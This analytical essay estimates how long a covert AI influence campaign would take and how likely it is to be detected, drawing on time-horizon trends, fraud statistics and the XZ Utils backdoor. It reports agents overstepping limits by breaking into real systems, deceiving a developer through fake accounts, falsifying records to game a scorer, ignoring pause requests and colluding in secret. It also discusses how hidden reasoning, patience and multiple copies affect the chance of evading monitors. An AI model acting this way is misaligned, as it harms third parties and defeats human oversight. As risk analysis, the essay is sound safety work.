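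Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, because the data are missing or the idea doesn't work. Such impossible tasks would distort an 80% horizon much as broken benchmark tasks distort a 99% horizon. METR can remove most of the broken tasks from its benchmark because it chooses its tasks in advance.

We can estimate the size of the effect from OpenAI's October rates. If 10% of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the possible ones would be 26 minutes instead of 16. If 20% were impossible, it would be 44 minutes. This would reduce Naam's ratio by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7. If the share of impossible tasks grew as researchers delegated more ambitious work, that could also have kept the 80% horizon nearly flat while agents improved.

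A bigger correction may be needed because METR's and OpenAI's estimates may assume different kinds of people. METR measures a task by how long a capable newcomer needs. OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a person would take, and if that person is one of OpenAI's researchers, they already know the code. On a few of METR's own software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A job that takes an insider 12 minutes could therefore take a newcomer one to three and a half hours, which would account for most of the gap by itself. OpenAI's September description of its method doesn't specify which kind of person the estimates assume, so the correction might not apply in full.

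Other errors could move the ratio either way. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated for METR's human times is relevant here too, since a classifier's guesses are unlikely to be better than METR's timings. Both internal horizons also fall in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes. If the companies' tasks behave like METR's, a slight gain in reliability could raise an agent's 80% horizon from five minutes to 30.

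If the index accounts for a factor of two, impossible tasks for 1.6 and familiarity with the code for five, the 33-fold gap shrinks to about twofold. Without the correction for familiarity, it would be about tenfold. These corrections may overlap, and excluding uncertain outcomes probably understates the gap. A remaining gap of a few times seems most likely, which would fit METR's findings on judgment and on code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use. OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite.

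Naam's ratios are therefore a poor measure of how much benchmarks exaggerate agents' ability, but his practical point mostly holds. Correcting for familiarity reconciles the two measures, but an OpenAI researcher who left an agent alone with a three-hour job in October could still expect it to fail more often than not.

Each of the finance agent's quarterly memos would take a skilled analyst a 40-hour week, but that analyst presumably knows the company. At METR's ratio for software, a newcomer might need between 200 and 720 hours. A one-week horizon on METR's scale might therefore not be enough for even one memo, unless the agent's notes and access to files gave it most of what an insider knows. Agents can read a company's files far faster than a new employee can, so they may make up some of this difference quickly, but they would have more trouble with knowledge the company has never written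 down.

### Trust and persuasion over weeks

An agent gathering influence inside a company would also have to affect what people believe and whom they rely on, and success at research tasks is poor evidence that it could. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon assesses "harmful manipulation", but as a form of misuse in which a person directs the model to manipulate others.

A short conversation with a model can have a lasting effect on people's beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. Three rounds of messages reduced their confidence in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. The model did not have to do anything to maintain the effect during those two months, and it was arguing for conclusions that the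 evidence supported.

Repeated contact is closer to what an influence campaign would involve. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues followed 981 people who used a chatbot over four weeks. Those who spent more time with it tended to report more loneliness and greater emotional dependence on it. Participants chose how much time to spend, so this pattern doesn't show that the chatbot caused the dependence.

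Emotional dependence is also different from professional trust. A manager might enjoy talking to an agent every day and still refuse to let it choose suppliers. Neither study measured whether an agent could win a colleague's confidence over many weeks and use that confidence to gain authority, as the finance agent would have to do before each quarterly meeting.

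## How long a covert influence campaign is as a task

The time horizon the finance agent needs depends on whether its two-year campaign is more like one long task or eight week-long ones. Human campaigns of similar length give a rough idea of the scale.

### What counts as one task

METR defines a task as a coherent, self-contained unit of work that doesn't split trivially into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task. Searching ten million words for a few facts isn't a long task either, because many people could share the search without talking to one another. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows the earlier attempts.

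A campaign can't be shared out in this way, because the fourth quarterly meeting can't happen before the first. But that order alone doesn't make it a long task in METR's sense. A night guard makes rounds every night for a year, yet a replacement could take over on any night with a page of instructions. Debugging is different because a replacement would have to learn so much before continuing. The length of a campaign in METR's sense therefore depends on how much an agent taking over halfway would need to know.

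A fresh agent with access to the company's files might be able to do the visible work, such as writing the next budget memo. The hidden work is more like debugging, where each step depends on earlier ones. If a manager asks why the agent wanted access to supplier data last spring, the answer has to fit what the agent told that manager at the time and what it told everyone else. Each person's reaction also changes what the agent can safely try next. A slow campaign would probably consist of many tasks that can be done separately, coordinated by a much smaller set of decisions that depend on one another.

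### How long human campaigns have taken

XZ Utils is a free compression program that many Linux systems use. Someone using the name Jia Tan worked on it as a helpful volunteer, became one of its maintainers, and eventually added a hidden backdoor. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, date this activity from 29 October 2021 to 28 March 2024. They say it lasted 2.6 years, but those dates are about 2.4 years apart.

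Most of the visible effort was ordinary maintenance. Jia Tan wrote more than 500 patches across several projects, or about 17 a month, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). Przymus and Durieux found that Jia Tan's work on XZ Utils included more documentation and translation than programming. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code, answered questions and prepared releases. Only eight of the changes were malicious, all made in 2024. Przymus and Durieux date the first to 22 January, while Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates the addition of the hidden code to 23 February. By either date, about 27 of the 29 months had passed.

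The record doesn't show how many hours this took. If the average patch took between one and four hours, 500 patches would take 500 to 2,000 hours, or between three work-months and a work-year. That estimate leaves out emails, the hidden code and any work under other names. Even the higher figure is only about 40% of a full-time job over 29 months, so the pace probably depended more on how quickly other people came to trust Jia Tan than on the amount of work. Przymus and Durieux expect language models to make it easier to build credibility this way. A model could write the patches in much less time, but handing over responsibility for the project would still take time.

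People who defraud their own employers provide many more cases. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), based on a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners of its members, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before someone detected it. A third lasted no more than six months, 22% lasted more than two years, and 5% lasted more than five. The median was eight months for ordinary employees, 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives.

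These durations aren't comparable to the 29 months in the XZ case, because ACFE counts from the start of the fraud, while the 29 months include all the honest work that came first. By ACFE's method, the XZ case lasted only one or two months. An executive whose fraud lasted 23 months may have spent ten years earning the position that made it possible.

ACFE doesn't report how many hours of work a fraud takes, and it could be very few. Someone who submits one false invoice a month, spending an hour on each, would spend 12 hours on a year-long fraud. Calendar time is therefore a poor guide to the time horizon an agent would need, but it determines how long other people have to notice.

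### Two years of exposure

If the chance of discovery in any month is p, and it stays the same throughout, the chance of remaining undetected after m months is

$$(1-p)^m$$

| Monthly chance of discovery | Undetected after 12 months | Undetected after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 79% |
| 3% | 69% | 48% |
| 5% | 54% | 29% |
| 10% | 28% | 8% |

The fraud figures suggest that rates of this size are realistic, at least for people. A median of 12 months corresponds to a monthly chance of detection of about 5.6%. At that rate, 25% of frauds would last more than two years and 3% more than five, close to the 22% and 5% that ACFE reports. The median for ordinary employees implies about 8% a month, and the median for owners and executives about 3%. If authority protects an agent in the same way, a campaign would become harder to detect as the agent gained authority.

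However, these rates come only from frauds that someone caught. ACFE asked each examiner for the largest case they had investigated, and included only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible. Choosing the largest cases probably overstates how long frauds usually last, because losses grow with time. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and more than $1.1 million for those that lasted over five years.

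Leaving out undetected frauds has the opposite effect on the odds of lasting two years. If half of all frauds never came to light and the other half followed ACFE's pattern, 61% of all frauds would remain undetected after two years, instead of 22%. The true share is unknown, and ACFE accepts that the extent of fraud may never be fully measurable. The XZ case also nearly went undetected. Andres Freund, the Microsoft engineer who discovered it, said that finding it "really required a lot of coincidences", as TechRepublic's *XZ Utils Supply Chain Attack* reports.

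An AI agent's monthly risk of being caught could be higher or lower than a person's. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's survey, and more than half of those tips came from employees. An agent that worked mainly with other agents would have fewer human colleagues who might become suspicious. But companies can record almost everything an agent does, and frauds caught by surveillance or monitoring had lasted a median of only six months.

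The risk of detection can also vary from month to month. An agent that does honest work for 20 months gives its overseers little to find. If it then faces a 5% monthly risk for the last four months, its chance of going undetected for the full two years is 81%. A patient campaign could therefore last much longer than the fraud figures suggest, as the XZ case did. During the honest months, however, it would gain only what people freely gave it.

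### When one discovery exposes every copy

Companies can run many copies of the same model, and it might seem that a larger number would improve the odds. If N copies run the same risk independently, and the discovery of any one exposes them all, the chance that the whole campaign remains undetected is

$$(1-p)^{Nm}$$

With a 1% monthly risk per copy, a single copy has a 79% chance of lasting two years. Ten copies have a 9% chance of all lasting that long, and a hundred have about 3 chances in 100 billion. For a hundred copies to have an even chance of all lasting two years, the monthly risk per copy would have to be about 1 in 3,500.

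If a discovery exposes only the copy involved, the effect is reversed, and about 79 of the hundred copies would still be undetected after two years. How much a discovery exposes depends largely on how the overseers respond. The other copies can carry on if the overseers treat the first case as an odd malfunction and restart the agent, but searching every copy's logs for the same behaviour may reveal most of them within days. Such a search is easier than investigating a hundred different people, because copies of one model are likely to behave alike.

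The formula probably overstates the copies' risk of being caught, because their risks aren't independent. If the same monitor catches the behaviour either everywhere or nowhere, adding copies makes little difference. Copies could also protect one another, for example if a company used one to review another's work. ACFE's figures show a similar pattern among people. The median fraud lasted 12 months whether it had one perpetrator, two, or at least three, although more participants should mean more opportunities for a mistake. The report doesn't establish why, but accomplices can sometimes approve one another's transactions.

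### Long projects that teams of agents have split up

Some very large projects have not required any single agent capable of doing the whole job. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected to need years to rewrite it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The agents took about 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

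Their early attempts failed. In a separate account of the project, Anthropic writes that the agents made some progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after they switched to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped build. Prove2Me keeps a shared map of mathematical statements and how they depend on one another. An agent could use the map to choose an unproved statement, work on it, and leave the result for the others. The final proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems.

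The company Axiom Math used a similar approach for an even larger proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The system split the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

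Later theorems in these projects relied on earlier ones, so the work wasn't just thousands of unrelated problems. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a project at Tsinghua University that formalised part of the same classification over about seven months. Its longest chain of dependent statements had 458 levels. The system recorded failed approaches so that agents wouldn't repeat them, and its longest single run lasted just over nine days.

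Such long chains are manageable because an agent can use a proved theorem knowing only what it states, not how another agent proved it or which attempts failed. A project that would take people years can therefore become a series of much shorter tasks, even though some of them must be done in order. This is good evidence that a project's task length isn't fixed, since it can fall sharply once someone finds a way to specify what each piece must deliver.

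### What these projects had that a covert campaign would lack

Lean checked whether each proof was correct, so the agents could fail repeatedly without harming the project. If an agent had a 50% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, and could try each of Axiom's 380 tasks up to 20 times, it would have a 99.96% chance of completing them all. Without a checker, an agent that got each task right 99% of the time would have only a 2% chance of getting all 380 right.

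The finance agent can test whether a memo's figures add up, but it has no such checker for a manager's trust.

The mathematical agents also coordinated openly. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues present Axiom's proof map on a public website in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. An agent running a covert campaign would need a similar record of its aims, its progress and what it had told each person, but that record would be evidence against it. Without one, the agent might lose track of its work, as the Fermat agents did before they had a shared map. It could keep shorter or vaguer notes, but they would be less useful to its successor.

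People also directed the mathematical work. In the Fermat project, this was limited to occasional instructions from Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, about which results to prioritise. Axiom's project relied more on people. Its website names 31 human contributors, and the agents started from a blueprint of the proof. 虎嗅网 reports that when the work exposed a false step in a published argument, Axiom worked with the mathematicians Lyons and Solomon on a new theorem to get around it.

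Agents don't always need this much direction. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code without active human intervention, and the compiler could build a version of Linux. But Carlini had chosen the goal, and a compiler's output is easy to test. The mathematical projects also had a published proof to follow, whereas an agent seeking influence would have to devise its own plan and revise it when people behaved unexpectedly.

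The lack of exact checking is probably the most serious of these differences. Carlini's project shows that agents can manage with little direction, and a campaign with only one agent at a time would need less coordination. But if an agent can't tell whether the last step worked, it may give its successor a false account, and every later step could build on that mistake.

### Whether fresh agents start at a disadvantage

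The falling hazard that Hamilton estimated is a further argument against splitting up a campaign. If an agent is most likely to fail early in a task, replacing one that has survived the early stages with a fresh agent means going through the riskiest period again.

In the Weibull model, splitting a task into n equal pieces, all of which must succeed, multiplies the exponent in the formula for success by

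$$n^{1-\kappa}$$

Splitting a task lowers the chance of success when κ is below 1, because this factor is then greater than 1, and raises it when κ is above 1. We can apply this to the finance agent's 320 hours of work, using a 27-hour time horizon and treating its eight quarterly jobs as equal parts of one task.

| Hazard during the task | One 320-hour run | Eight 40-hour runs, all successful |
|---|---|---|
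| Falling (κ = 0.6) | 4.7% | 0.09% |
| Constant (κ = 1) | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Rising (κ = 1.9) | 1 in 10³³ | 8 in a million |

With a falling hazard, one continuous run is about 50 times as likely to succeed as eight separate ones. But after Zhao's analysis, the case for a falling hazard within tasks looks weak. If the hazard is constant, fresh agents are no more likely to fail early on than later, so splitting up a task doesn't change the chance of success. If the hazard rises, as METR's repeated runs tentatively suggest, splitting up the task helps.

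The argument also assumes that every piece must succeed on the first attempt. If an agent can recognise a failed piece and safely repeat it, splitting is better even with a falling hazard. Each 40-hour piece has a 42% chance of success, so all eight would take about 19 attempts on average, or 770 hours of task length. Completing the whole job in a single run would take an average of about 21 attempts of 320 hours each, or nearly 6,800 hours if every attempt ran to the end. Failed pieces could be repeated in the mathematical projects. In a covert campaign, that would be true of much of the visible work but not of the steps that might expose the campaign.

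Fresh agents may still be at a disadvantage whatever the shape of the hazard, because they know only what their predecessors wrote down. For the finance agent, whether the longest piece of connected work is nearer 40 hours or 320 depends on the quality of those notes. A campaign as large as the XZ case could require up to 2,000 hours of connected work if none of it could be split up, although that seems unlikely because so much of the XZ work was routine documentation and translation. The length of work an agent would need to manage therefore plausibly ranges from about a work-week to a work-year, depending mostly on how much of its hidden history it could safely pass on.

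## Evidence on concealment and steady purpose in AI agents

A time horizon doesn't measure whether an agent could hide part of what it has done, or whether it would still pursue the same aim months later. METR's tasks mostly give an agent nothing to hide and no competing aim to maintain. The evidence on these two abilities comes from tests of reasoning that models don't write out, risk assessments, and several incidents in 2026 in which agents broke into real computer systems.

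### Planning that leaves no written trace

Agents work through hard problems by writing out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. Developers have people and other AI models check this text for signs of misbehaviour. A model also does some reasoning in the internal calculations that produce each word, which researchers can interpret only crudely. The more planning a model can do in those calculations, the less its written reasoning would reveal about a hidden aim.

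Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, estimated how much models can do without written reasoning in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, published in December 2025. He gave models fairly easy competition mathematics problems, required an immediate answer, and fitted the same kind of curve that METR uses to the results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling about every nine months. The human times were rougher than METR's because Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long a typical contestant would need.

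With written reasoning and tools, the same model had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on METR's suite, about 90 times as long. This ratio is only approximate because the two figures come from different kinds of problem. If horizons with written reasoning keep doubling every 3.6 months and those without it every nine months, the ratio will double every six months. Agents would then depend more and more on reasoning that someone could read.

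That is reassuring if an agent has to plan a whole campaign in its head, but it might not have to. The finance agent could write its budget memo openly and silently decide only which of two defensible forecasts to put first. A person might make that choice in a minute. The relevant comparison is therefore between the unwritten horizon and the hardest decision the agent has to hide, which could take far less time than the whole campaign.

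Memory is a bigger obstacle. A model loses whatever it worked out internally when the session ends, unless some trace of it remains in a file or developers train the model on the result. An agent could keep a hidden aim for a year only if it had acquired the aim in training, kept it in notes, or arrived at it again in each session. Of these, only notes would also preserve what the agent had told people, and overseers could read the notes.

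A model's written reasoning can also fail to show why it acts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raised the possibility of misaligned reasoning being "instinctual" and so going unnoticed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, describes more signs that the model recognised evaluations and, in some tests, greater success at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Monitoring written reasoning could therefore become less informative even while models can complete only short tasks without it.

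### Low risk because of limited capability

Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models to be low as of July 2026, up from "very low" in its previous assessment, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then argues that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Finally, it argues that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe even if the models were misaligned. For misalignment that is unknown and pervasive, the case closest to slow influence-seeking, Anthropic claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work.

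Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, those capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and models might recognise evaluations more often than it thinks. The first would directly undermine the opening claim, and the third would weaken the tests that support several of the other claims.

In METR's outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also judged the risk to be low, as their best guess, but had much less confidence in the reasoning. They based this judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher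 risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions.

The argument that a system is safe because it can do little weakens as the system becomes more capable. METR's review of the assessment for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 relied on limited capabilities, and by October 2026, a year later, METR was applying similar reasoning to much stronger models. If the longest time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it triples in the six months that Anthropic's report covers and nearly doubles in the three months between mid-July and METR's review.

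Limits on what AI agents can do are also becoming harder to demonstrate. In its June tests, METR could not put an upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's capabilities, so its judgment depended partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. In November, METR accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

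Nobody has measured a doubling time for covert capability, so it is uncertain how soon the argument will stop holding. Covert capability would increase tenfold in a year if it grew in step with ordinary horizons, and about two and a half times if it grew only as fast as Greenblatt's unwritten horizon. In either case, the conclusion that risk is low would eventually need other support, such as better monitoring or better evidence about models' motives, neither of which improves automatically as models become more capable.

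### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. All four happened during security exercises in which the model had to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

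The incidents comprised seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each, on work that might have taken a person a week or more. The models kept pursuing a difficult goal for hours, through many setbacks. Claude Mythos 5, for example, published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database.

Anthropic found no aim beyond completing the exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide the evidence. It concluded that the models were reckless, meaning willing to keep trying even when this could cause harm, and that their reasoning was biased, because they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. In July, the company had said that the models attacked real systems because they thought the systems were simulated. It later regretted making such strong claims based on what the models had written about their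 beliefs.

Its investigators tested those beliefs by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. When investigators questioned it afterwards, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Adjusting an account to suit the audience is a small part of what concealment requires, although the model did this only when questioned.

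An internal research model behaved less consistently when tested with the same method. In the original run, it stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in that run, it continued attacking in most of the new runs. An agent whose copies make different choices in the same situation would find it hard to carry out a plan that every copy must follow.

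In a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 deceived people more deliberately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

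This is the incident most like the XZ Utils case, because it involved a false identity and a developer's approval. But Jia Tan did useful work for more than two years before adding malicious code, whereas Mythos 5 tried to get approval within a single test.

In Anthropic's reconstruction of one exercise, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the improvement in the UK test, which could reflect better training or models recognising that they were being tested. If recognition explains much of the improvement, good behaviour in tests will be weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

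### The breach at OpenAI

The longest of the 2026 incidents took place inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents that were supposed to be working separately. Over the next two months, agents used a shared internal service as a message board and gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended them to have. A security alert on 19 July led to the discovery of this activity, almost ten weeks after the first note.

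No single agent worked throughout those ten weeks. In early July, engineers repairing the service unknowingly erased the first message board, and on 8 July agents in a new set of security tests built another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that by 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

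The agents' apparent aim was to pass the tests. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI thought the agents were mainly looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues thought they were looking more for information about how the automatic scorer worked, because many already had the secret data and believed the scorer would reject it unless they had obtained it in the intended way. Agents spent days on this problem, although the scorer made no such check.

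At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. In every case the researchers saw, the agents said they wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. They often discussed this openly in their written reasoning.

This distinction is less reassuring than it sounds, because people rely on the same records. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) judged that current AIs were still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers and that the recent incidents had left plenty of evidence. But he warned that records help only if an agent can't interfere with them, and recommended protecting the software that stores and displays them as critical security infrastructure.

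Some agents' aims changed partway through. According to OpenAI, they stopped working on their own tasks and began to gain access and collect information that might be useful to what they called the "collective". Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. This was influence-seeking, but it was neither slow nor well hidden, and it grew out of attempts to pass a test.

The shared effort was also fragile. Agents interfered with one another's work and ignored requests to pause. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after many runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators Wijk and colleagues had identified. The attack had also produced little that helped with the scorer. Other agents kept working their way into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

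Access and behavioural tendencies both outlasted individual agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in a separate test, another internal model found and used administrative access material that earlier agents had left behind. After engineers erased the first message board, new agents built a second without needing to remember the first. OpenAI also found that severe forms of unauthorised communication had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model.

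If all copies of an agent shared a tendency, a campaign could have some continuity without incriminating notes. For example, if every new copy of the finance agent were inclined to ask for a little more authority, the agent's remit might grow for years even though no copy knew what the others had done. Like drift, this would not need a long time horizon, but it would fail wherever the copies had to tell a consistent story.

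When OpenAI finally understood the breach, it isolated the main model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI also shut down the service on which its training ran and paused some training for two weeks. These measures affected far more than the agents responsible, so in this case discovering some of the agents did put the rest at risk.

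### No known case of a months-long hidden aim

Arguably, none of these incidents is an example of slow influence-seeking. The longest runs in Anthropic's cases lasted less than a day and a half, and the ten weeks in OpenAI's case were a series of separate efforts. The agents' actions were aimed at completing an exercise or scoring well, and the agents mostly left their reasoning where people could read it. No AI agent is publicly known to have pursued a hidden aim of its own for months. The incidents fit Redwood Research's account of fitness-seeking better than Carlsmith's account of a schemer that behaves well while it waits.

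These incidents may even count slightly against the idea that these models are patient schemers. A model that was quietly building trust would have good reason not to break into another company to improve a test score. But this inference applies only to the models and copies that misbehaved, and investigators are most likely to find the careless ones.

How much the absence of a known case should reassure us depends on the chance that someone would have found one. Suppose that P is the probability, before looking, that a campaign exists, and d is the chance that overseers would have detected it by now. If they have found nothing, the probability falls to

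$$\frac{P(1-d)}{1-Pd}$$

If the starting probability is 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, a 90% chance of detection would lower it to about 1%, a 50% chance to about 5%, and a 10% chance to 9%.

The record suggests that d is well below 90% for behaviour that unfolds slowly. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026 and remained unknown until August. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. At OpenAI, a team saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May, but the people handling the July security incident did not know what this meant. In both cases, overseers were slow to recognise behaviour that the agents were not trying to hide.

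Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. This is useful evidence about break-ins, but the search looked for signs of internet access, mostly in tests and training. It would not have flagged a finance agent that recommended a slightly larger role for itself every quarter. Anthropic also tested its monitors on the earlier incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but the monitors that review written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case.

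Outside assessments have had little time to look for patterns that develop slowly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a one-month pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If an agent carried out a covert campaign over two years, an assessor who looked at one month of it might see only ordinary work, especially if the agent did mostly useful work.

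The agents are also very new. Claude Opus 4.6, the first model in METR's January suite with a horizon of about 12 hours, came out in February 2026. A campaign that began on the day of its release would have run for only ten months by early December, less time than the median fraud in ACFE's survey. Even if capable agents had started such campaigns immediately, we might not know yet.

This does not make a hidden campaign likely. If P is very small to begin with, it stays very small even when the chance of detection is low. The short unwritten horizon, the muddled coordination at OpenAI and the short-range motives in nearly every known incident are better reasons to think P is small for present models than the lack of a discovered case. Finding nothing would be stronger evidence only if overseers compared an agent's requests and recommendations over many months, across sessions that each look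 ordinary. Anthropic's and OpenAI's investigations started from break-ins, which are much easier to recognise.

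## Projected dates for month-long and year-long tasks, and the premises behind them

Kinniment and colleagues put the longest time horizon at 27 hours in November 2026 and its doubling time at 3.6 months. If that trend continued, agents would reach month-long software tasks in under ten months and year-long ones in a little under two years. A covert campaign differs from those tasks in several ways that each move the dates, and we can calculate by how much by changing one premise at a time.

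### Extending the trend

If the longest horizon is H₀ on date t₀ and doubles every D months, it reaches a longer length H on the date

$$t = t_0 + D\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{H}{H_0}\right)$$

A work-month of 167 hours is about six times as long as 27 hours, or 2.6 doublings away. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 74 times as long, or 6.2 doublings away. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, agents would reach month-long tasks in 9.5 months and year-long tasks in 22 months. If it doubles every seven months, the rate Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, they would need 18 and 43 months.

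These dates are slightly too late because they count from the day METR published its results, whereas METR's trend is based on model release dates. Faisal lists GPT-6 Astra among the models that did well in the November update, and Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives its launch date as 3 September. If the 27-hour figure is for that model, every date moves about two and a half months earlier.

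| Starting point | Doubling time | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's results, 20 November 2026 | 3.6 months | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| METR's results, 20 November 2026 | 7 months | June 2028 | July 2030 |
| GPT-6 Astra's release, 3 September 2026 | 3.6 months | June 2027 | July 2028 |
| GPT-6 Astra's release, 3 September 2026 | 7 months | March 2028 | April 2030 |

The rest of this section counts from November, so readers who prefer the release date can subtract two and a half months.

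The choice of doubling time moves the projected date for work-year tasks by 21 months, far more than any likely error in the starting horizon would. ErnestScribbler calculated a factor of 2.3 for errors in the human times. That equals 1.2 doublings, or four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one.

The formula also assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, a span of almost four doublings. If there were a similar flat stretch between a day and a year, agents would get through nearly four of the remaining 6.2 doublings with little added difficulty, and at the faster rate they would reach the work-year around July 2027. A stretch of the same width where difficulty rose steeply could delay it by years. Nguyen and Fithian recommend checking their diagnostic plots whenever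 a benchmark adds longer tasks. That advice is sensible here because more than 98% of a work-year lies beyond the measured horizon.

### Better or worse odds of success

All these dates are for a 50% chance of success. If the hazard rate is constant, an 80% chance requires a 50% horizon about three times as long as the task, which adds 1.6 doublings. A 99% chance requires a horizon about 69 times as long as the task, which adds 6.1 doublings.

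| Chance of finishing a 2,000-hour task | 3.6-month doubling | 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| 80% | March 2029 | June 2031 |
| 99% | August 2030 | January 2034 |

A constant hazard gives the smallest delay of the three curves fitted to METR's data. Requiring 99% success adds 8.3 doublings under the log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, and 10.2 under the Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6. The Weibull delay would move the projected date for work-year tasks to October 2031, even at the faster rate.

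These delays stay constant only if the horizons for different success rates grow at the same pace. METR expects the horizons to do this because its 50% and 80% horizons have done so.

An agent that could tolerate a high risk of failure might start much sooner. Under a constant hazard, a 10% chance of completing a 2,000-hour task would require a 50% horizon of about 600 hours, which the faster trend reaches in March 2028. Under the log-logistic curve, it would require only about 130 hours, which the trend reaches in July 2027. The same trend therefore gives dates from mid-2027 to late 2031 for a year-long task, depending on the required chance of success and on the success curve, which nobody has measured for tasks that long.

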